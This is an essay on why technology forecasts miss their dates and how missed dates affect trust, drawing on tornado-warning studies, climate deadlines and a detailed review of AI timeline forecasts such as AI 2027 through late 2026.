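The date is hard to forecast when a technology depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. If the idea has a 3.4% chance of being found in any year, the median wait is 20 years, but there is a one in ten chance that it takes about three years or less, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 66. Even a forecaster who knew these odds exactly could predict a date that was far too early or far too late. Forecasters who don't notice that an idea is missing tend to predict too early a date. Those who do notice tend to predict too late a date, because there seems to be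 little progress until the idea is found, as with control in powered flight.

**Forecasters can benefit from predicting a particular date.** An inventor seeking money benefits from an early date, while an official who would look foolish after a false alarm benefits from a late one. Farmer and Lafond list vested interests and herding, in which experts copy one another, among the weaknesses of expert opinion. They note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Underestimating a technology's cost also leads forecasters to predict its wide use too early.

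**A forecast can change when the event happens.** A warning can lead people to delay or prevent the event, as Kennedy's forecast of the spread of nuclear weapons may have done, and the predicted date then looks too early. A hopeful forecast can attract money and people that bring the event forward, making the predicted date too late. If the forecaster had counted on that extra effort and it never came, the date was too early.

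### Amara's law

Amara's law, the best-known rule about these errors, is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Writers usually credit it to Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, and date it to 1978, but the references commonly given for the wording are from decades later. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when Licklider's *Libraries of the Future* quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

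People may overestimate a technology's early effect and underestimate its later effect because they expect steady growth when the growth is exponential. Suppose the effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while people expect it to rise by 30 a year. They would predict 151 after five years and 301 after ten, but the actual figures would be 32 and 1,024. Video calling fits this pattern, since early hopes for it were too high and later doubts went too far.

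Systematic studies give Amara's law less support. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was if anything slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of what the law predicts, although few of their records were long enough to test this. In Mullins's sample of long-range forecasts, the events that did happen were about as likely to come early as late. Neither study tests the law directly, because the law is about a technology's effects, while Farmer and Lafond studied costs and Mullins studied dates. Farmer and Lafond also used a formula to make their forecasts, which removes the human over-optimism that the law describes.

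Some famous forecasts also break the law by being too pessimistic about the short run. Wilbur Wright underestimated how soon people would fly two years before he did it, and the CIA made the same mistake about a Soviet bomb that was only days away. A defender could reply that these were forecasts of an invention, not of its effects. Because the law doesn't define where the short run ends, a defender can usually find some reading that fits. The law also gives no grounds for moving a particular date by a particular number of years.

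### Finding the cause of a miss

Several of these causes produce the same error, so its sign alone cannot identify the cause. The following checks usually narrow it down:

1. Date the demonstration, the first practical use and mass adoption separately. If the demonstration came on time and wide use came late, look at adoption or at a part that was not ready.
2. Identify the quantity that the forecaster expected to rise. If it rose on schedule and the technology still didn't work, the threshold was wrong. If it reached the expected level early or late, the rate was wrong.
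3. Compare any error in the rate with the technology's normal variation. If Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for an error that large, bad luck is a sufficient explanation.
4. If no measured quantity explains the date, ask what was the last thing to fall into place, and whether anyone had known it was missing.
5. Check whether the money, staff and laws that the forecast assumed were there, and whether the forecast itself changed them.
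6. Look for what the forecaster stood to gain, and for private estimates that differ from the public one. This check comes last because a motive is easy to allege after any miss.

Simon's chess forecast shows how the checks can separate rival explanations. The demonstration itself came 29½ years late, so slow adoption doesn't explain the error. Simon blamed the lack of an increase in effort, which falls under the fifth check. But no amount of effort on computer chess would have produced a machine as fast as Deep Blue by 1967. If chess strength depended on computing power that doubled every two years, a delay of 29½ years means that Simon underestimated the computing power needed by a factor of about 28,000. More effort could have closed that gap only by finding a method that needed much less computing, and nobody had found one by 1997.

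## What a missed date does to trust and to support for action

People who see a forecast fail seldom work out why, and they may just take the next one less seriously. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The US Army's first refusal of the Wrights and the cuts to AI funding in the 1970s both look like examples, though each had other possible causes. Weather warnings allow better tests of the effect, because forecasters issue thousands of them and soon learn which were wrong.

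An early date could also help if it persuades people to prepare. A forecaster might then accept some loss of trust in exchange.

### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms, is about three in four nationally. Nobody officially tells the public afterwards which warnings were false alarms, so people form their own impression.

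Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries in places with different ratios. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), telephoned people soon after severe weather in their county and asked what they had done. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern states. The results seem to conflict:

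| Study | Data | Where false alarms were more common | Where people thought they were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 interviews after 17 weather events, 2008–2010 | Less protective action | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys, 4,162 people | No difference in protective action | More protective action |

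Simmons and Sutter found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio (a typical difference between places) went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms and the length of notice mattered about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. But they counted casualties rather than how many people took shelter, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may be more dangerous for reasons their model did not account for.

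Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing actual behaviour. By their estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. In a county where 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would do so. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell further, by about 39%.

They urged caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65. Everyone in a county shared the same ratio, so the comparison depends more on 17 places than on 804 people. The model also did not account for tornado strength, although the events ranged from false alarms to some of the most violent storms.

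Their interviewees had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate the frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. People who trusted their local weather forecasters gave lower ratings, but the official ratio made no significant difference to the ratings.

Many of them also did not share the official definition of a false alarm. About 41% described it as a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or went elsewhere, and 35% as a warning that nobody should have given. A few thought the forecasters were lying. Someone in the first group may not count a warning as a failure even when the predicted storm doesn't happen.

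All three sets of results can be true. Lim and colleagues studied one region, and if its counties have similar ratios, a real effect would be hard to detect. The studies also measured different outcomes. A few households that ignore a warning can add noticeably to the deaths from a violent tornado while hardly changing the average survey answer.

People may also react to false alarms without keeping count of them. Someone who has heard many false sirens may look out of the window before going down to the basement, yet tell an interviewer that false alarms are rare. That would explain why the actual false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour in the telephone interviews but the perceived ratio did not.

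The most surprising finding was that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves. The protective behavior could be the cause rather than the effect, because a family that goes to the basement at every warning has more reason to remember the false alarms.

False alarms therefore probably make some people slower to take shelter, but the effect is too weak to appear in every study. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found no effect.

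### A test with road salt

In an experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms each person experiences. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 psychology students played the role of a company that treats a town's roads to prevent ice. The students saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and some also received advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

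At those prices, even a perfect adviser has to give many false alarms. Leaving the roads unsalted costs an average of $5,000 times the chance of freezing, which is more than the $1,000 cost of salting whenever that chance is above 20%. An adviser who recommends salt at a 25% chance of freezing will see no ice three times out of four but still save the company money on average.

Some students received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. Others received 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms. The students with more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, but the false-alarm rates differed by only four percentage points, so a larger difference might have done more harm.

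Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms. Students followed the advice more often and made better decisions, probably because a student who has read "30% chance of freezing" can see why salting made sense even though the road stayed clear. A later behavioural economics experiment found a similar weakness in simply telling people to take a precaution. It also found that a forecast with both a probability and a recommendation captured most of the benefit of each.

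The participants were students playing for course credit and a chance of prize money, and they found out quickly whether each forecast was right. Still, the result is good evidence that a forecaster can lose trust by giving sound advice without stating the probability behind it.

### Whether numbers protect a forecaster

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how a forecaster's reputation changes when an improbable event happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's estimate of the chance that lava would flow 3.5 kilometres from a volcano. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, then learned that the lava had flowed that far and rated the volcanologist again.

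The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Using both, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", reduced credibility significantly more than using the number alone.

Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of a flood and a forest fire. Ranges of 10–30% and 15–25% protected the forecaster as well as the single figure of 20%, so being open about uncertainty did no harm. But these were ranges of probability, and the experiments do not test whether a range of dates such as "between 2028 and 2040" is safer than "2033".

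The wording had no consistent effect on what people said they would do. In the first experiment, it made no difference to whether they would evacuate a nearby city. In the other two, people were willing to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, even though they thought less of the forecaster. People can lose trust in a forecaster and still be willing to prepare, especially when the forecaster's mistake was to make a real danger sound improbable.

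Later experiments, in which 859 people judged a financial adviser, explain why numbers had helped. The adviser said that a share price was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or gave the chance as 20% or 25%. If the price rose anyway, the adviser who had used a number was more credible, as before, but if it did not rise, the one who had said "unlikely" was more credible. "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while a low number points less clearly either way, so people give a forecaster who says "unlikely" more blame if the event happens and more credit if it doesn't.

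When the adviser called a rise "likely", or gave it a 70% or 75% chance, using a word or a number made no difference, whether the forecast proved right or wrong. In earlier work, Jenkins and colleagues had also found no difference when a "likely" event failed to happen. A forecast that AGI is likely by 2027 would be this kind of mistake if 2027 passes without it. Numbers have an advantage when the mistake is the opposite one, such as calling AGI "unlikely" before 2030 and then seeing it arrive in 2029.

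How high the stated probability is should matter much more than whether the forecaster uses a word or a number. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is sound or knows nothing, and that without a sound forecast the event has a 10% chance of happening by the date. These are the results if the date passes without it:

| Forecaster's stated chance | Chance of a miss if the forecaster is sound | Listener's belief that the forecaster is sound, after a miss |
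|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 30% | 70% | 44% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. Each figure is the chance of a miss if the forecaster is sound, divided by the sum of that chance and the 90% chance of a miss if the forecaster is not sound. After a miss, a listener should lose most of their trust in a confident forecaster but little in one who gave a 30% chance.

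Real listeners may not judge forecasts so carefully. In the second experiment with the financial adviser, people judged the adviser mainly by whether the advice they had read into the forecast turned out well. Once the researchers allowed for that, the accuracy of the stated probability was almost unrelated to the adviser's credibility. If AGI has not arrived by 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance by 2027 may still lose the trust of people who took the forecast as advice to prepare.

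### Climate deadlines that passed

Forecasts of climate catastrophe resemble AI timelines more closely than warnings of local dangers like tornadoes and volcanoes do, because they concern the whole world and look decades ahead. For *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 such predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the catastrophe.

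About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with fewer than half for other people. But forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer search results online, so anyone who learned about climate forecasts from the web was more likely to come across the overconfident ones.

They also found that forecasters looked an average of 22 years ahead in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years ahead in the 68 made later, and concluded that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. But the later forecasts varied widely. At least 37 of the 68 had expired by the end of 2020, so more than half covered about 20 years or less, and some must have covered much longer periods.

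Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can weaken the public's trust in climate science. Fischbeck compared the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf and said that after many failures, "I may be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously." This is a reasonable guess, but they counted forecasts, hedges and search results, and did not ask anyone whether a missed date had changed their opinion of climate scientists.

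Even the finding about search results has other explanations. Two of the forecasters singled out for repeated failures are the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles. A prince's warning will attract attention whether or not he hedges it, and non-scientists hedge less often, so fame could explain part of the difference. Some of the failures are also less clear than the count suggests, because Prince Charles, like Kennedy with nuclear weapons, warned of what would happen if people did not act.

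Still, the difference in visibility matters for trust if hedging causes even part of it. The public may judge a whole field by its most confident members, so careful forecasters could lose credibility over dates they never gave.

### What a near date gains

One reason to give an early date anyway is the hope that it will make people act. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this for AI. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about job losses from "transformative AI". The three texts were meant to differ only in the date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060.

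According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people in the three groups read in March 2024 that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

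Nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, and they did not raise support for limits on automation, money for retraining, or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups and compared them with the control group, they found that reading any of the texts increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for policies.

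When each group was compared separately with the control group, only the group that read 2060 was significantly more worried about losing jobs. This does not establish that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because one group's result can reach statistical significance while another's just misses it, even if the two groups hardly differ.

Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a date two years away. They did not test this, and other evidence is mixed. In the survey behind *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast for AGI was two years away, which implies that many people would not have found 2026 absurd. But respondents to another survey put AGI more than 20 years away. Answers this far apart suggest that many people have no settled view, and perhaps that they understand "AGI" differently.

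Another possible reason support did not move is that it was already high. The survey with the two-year median also found that 63% of people supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. A date cannot persuade people who already want the policy, but there was still room for concern to rise.

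The simplest explanation is that news about automation rarely changes what people want the government to do, whatever date is forecast. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three earlier experiments in which Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers.

Making a risk feel personal can sometimes do more. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how a possible event would affect their own lives. One experiment was about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). Writing these stories made the risk feel closer than an expert's story on a related subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively.

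Support for policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but by only 0.16 in the one on science funding. The second effect came from people who knew little about the subject, and those who knew more hardly changed their views. If most people have already formed an opinion about AI and jobs, a vivid story may not change their views much either. Ashkinaze and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to make risks feel closer had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

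The subject of a warning may matter more than its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested AI messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. Menon and Zhang had therefore chosen one of the more promising themes, but a near date still did not increase support.

The experiment has limits. Participants read one short text and answered straight away, whereas people hear real forecasts repeatedly over several years, often along with news of what AI can do. The participants were also members of the general public, most of whom don't have to plan around the date as a minister would when deciding whether to start a five-year retraining programme.

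The experiment did not test what happens after a date has passed, but a follow-up could. One group read that AI would threaten their jobs in 2026. If most of them still have those jobs in January 2027, researchers could show all four groups a new forecast and see whether the 2026 group trusts it less than the others do.

On present evidence, a forecaster who names an early date only to rouse the public risks losing trust, and the most direct experiment did not find the hoped-for benefit. A forecaster who believes the early date still has good reason to give it, because people who have to plan need the best estimate, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion.

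### From tornado warnings to AGI

No study described here measured trust before and after a missed date for a new technology. The research on false alarms is mostly about repeated local warnings, which differ from AI timelines in several ways.

A tornado warning expires within hours, and the danger passes too. If someone forecasts AGI for 2027 and it has not arrived by 2028, it may still be coming, and may be closer than when they made the forecast. A missed date is a reason to doubt the forecaster's timing, but someone who concludes that AGI will never come is also rejecting the direction, which is a larger mistake than ignoring one tornado warning.

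People in a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year, nearly all from the same agency, and can learn how far to trust it. But AGI forecasts come from many people who use different definitions, and each forecast takes years to check. This slow feedback could weaken the cry-wolf effect, because people forget who said what. It could also make people distrust forecasters more widely, if they remember only that "the experts" were wrong.

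Responding also takes more from a government than from a household. Going to the basement takes a few minutes, so a cautious family can keep doing it even after many false alarms. A government that rewrites its laws or retrains a workforce for the wrong year has used up money and political support that it may not get again. Officials could therefore become sceptical after fewer false alarms than households do.

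Some of the findings probably carry over, because they concern how people read forecasts in general. One is the advantage of giving probabilities, which appeared with road ice forecasts and makes sense for any forecast that people might otherwise mistake for a certainty. Another is that trust and action are only weakly linked. People in the flood and fire experiments thought less of the forecaster but still paid more for insurance.

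Volcanoes offer a closer comparison than tornadoes because major eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts a false alarm with failures to warn. In 1976–77, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, and later assessments judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption did not come. The failures to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. Four cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that forecasters may damage their reputations more by saying a disaster is far off than by warning too soon.

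The same paper argues that people are most likely to stop complying when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead, like fire-danger ratings. A forecast year for AGI is especially easy to take as a yes-or-no prediction, as the misreading of AI 2027's title shows.

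## How AI forecasts made since 2024 have fared

On 3 April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over programming around the start of 2027, then AI research, and is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by the end of that year. It includes numerical forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues and much else, so readers can check it against events. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

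The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an essay in 2021 describing how AI might develop up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of his co-authors on the new scenario, says that a reader who overlooked the date on the 2021 essay could have taken it for a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years.

The title uses the team's modal year for AGI, but their medians were later. The median was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong record in forecasting competitions. So even Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

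### The delayed doomsday of January 2026

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his AI timeline. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had moved his forecast later, but some of the papers measured the change badly.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, lists mistakes in press coverage of the group's forecasts. Some articles compared the old modal year, 2027, with a date from the team's new computer model. The model gave that date when every input took its middle value, which can be quite different from the median date. The project's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, but the press presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

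The table compares only medians. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than most.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

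Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Measured from the modal year of 2027 instead of their April 2025 medians, the shifts are about three and a half years for Kokotajlo and seven and a half for Lifland.

Both men had previously moved their forecasts earlier by much more. In 2018 Kokotajlo's stated odds implied a median of roughly 2070, and by November 2020 he saw an even chance that by 2030 it would be too late to change course. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by April 2025. Kokotajlo's earlier change was about 16 times as large as his later one, and Lifland's was about eight times as large.

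### Turning a pace into a date

Forecasters can score a dated scenario long before its last date by comparing the pace of events with the pace it predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their measure, the pace ratio, is the inverse of the timing ratio. It is 1 when events keep up with the scenario and 0.5 when they take twice as long.

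For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, leading AI companies were worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace ratio is about 0.33 and the timing ratio about 3.

Results on other measures were very different. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) reached about $20 billion, a little above the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, the scenario's figure for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best model scored 74.5%.

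Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 0.65 times the pace they had forecast. They averaged over categories of prediction. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. One of their graphs also contained an error. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, but 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve.

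The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 0.65, and that neither directly measures what AI can do in the real world. The amount by which AI speeds up software research had reached only 17% of its forecast value. This makes the objection serious, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so the scenario had begun from too high a figure. One of the scenario's authors also replied that company revenue, which is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark, had since overtaken the forecast.

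Dividing the scenario's wait for an event by the pace ratio gives a new date for that event. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after April 2025. At a pace of 0.65, that would take 32 months, moving the date to December 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives 33 months into the scenario, at the end of 2027, would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029.

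| Pace ratio | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The calculation assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the whole sequence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It is just as possible that progress will be faster than the calculation assumes, because most of the scenario's acceleration happens in 2027, when AI does the research, and data from 2025 could not test that part.

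*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the estimate had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 by August 2026. The scenario's political predictions had been less accurate. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies together into one national effort by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that.

### The dates move earlier again

The team's later forecasts use a more precise milestone for coding, the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

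They gave several reasons. METR's time horizons were still growing quickly, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one new model that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months, so his judgement of that model explains roughly a third of his change.

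In August the team tried another method, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, thought that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A pace ratio of 0.75 had given the summer of 2027.

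That method depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR's staff thought these figures were too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. If the true value in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or May 2029.

A much bigger revision came in November, in response to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

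All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define it as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's members put the chance of AGI before 2028, by the strict definition above, at between 35% and 65%. A reader who delayed a plan by several years because of the January headlines would have had to reverse that delay within ten months.

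The November forecast rests on less evidence than its confidence suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. If AI is responsible for four-fifths of that smaller acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated for Anthropic, its contribution is about 1.3 instead of 1.7. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in more than one way.

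Lifland and colleagues checked their result with simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend in a straight line or at a constant growth rate. These gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement gives the result some support, but nearly all the methods assume that the trends of the past year will continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a real possibility.

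These forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose, so a deliberate slowdown could later become an excuse for a missed forecast. The slowdowns announced so far are too small to justify that excuse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thought this modeled delay was slightly too short. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months. Delays of this size will not explain a failure to reach that milestone by the end of 2028.

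### Most forecasters expected slower progress

Even at a pace of 0.65, the scenario was closer to events than most forecasts of the time. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that asks the same questions of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting world events.

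| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd 23%, the average well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
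| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd joined the panel in August 2025. If the others made their time-horizon forecasts that month, they expected AI to take 16 months to reach a level it reached in eight, a timing ratio of 0.5. Todd was one of the optimists, but his own forecast for FrontierMath was further off. He expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% after about 13 months. Treating those scores as equivalent gives a ratio between 0.2 and 0.25.

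Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters are used to questions about elections and wars, where it is usually wise to assume that little will change. That assumption would make them underestimate a quantity that doubles every few months, although Todd's figures cannot show that this was the cause.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score grows by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to treat it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%.

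Todd scored only questions that he had answered himself, so his review is not a random sample. Several of the questions also measure nearly the same thing, how well AI does at mathematics and programming when a computer can check the answer, so three surprises on them are closer to one independent surprise than to three. Some forecasts overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a survey in which forecasters expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two.

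People who study AI closely also underestimated how far ahead it was on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on such software tasks is around twenty times as long as on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. At METR's latest doubling time, that roughly fivefold error amounts to about eight months of progress.

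### Mathematics arrives 28 years early

The largest miss since 2024 concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the main AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

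In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November an AI proof settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on since 1859. Researchers had forecast a wait of nearly 30 years, but November 2026 was less than two years after the survey. The timing ratio is about 0.07, so the error is almost as large as the one in Wilbur Wright's forecast that people would not fly for fifty years.

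Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea, but the gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

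The survey result shows that more than a thousand specialists can together forecast a date that is far too late, much as the CIA's analysts did for the Soviet bomb. But it is only one question, and it does not imply that the same researchers are wrong by the same factor about AGI, since a proof is unusually easy to check and the work in most jobs is not.

### What company leaders said about code

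The heads of AI companies have mostly erred the other way, by predicting progress too early, and their errors have been smaller. Todd found that it would have worked well to assume that whatever they forecast for six months ahead would take six to 18 months, a timing ratio between 1 and 3.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most ridiculed forecast. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025, he said the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

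| Reading of "90% of the code" | What happened | Timing ratio, from the six-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code written at Anthropic | True by October 2025, by Amodei's account | About 1.2 |
| All code written anywhere | Not true in September 2025, with no reliable count since | Above 1 |
| The work of software engineers | No Automated Coder by August 2026 | Above 2.8 |

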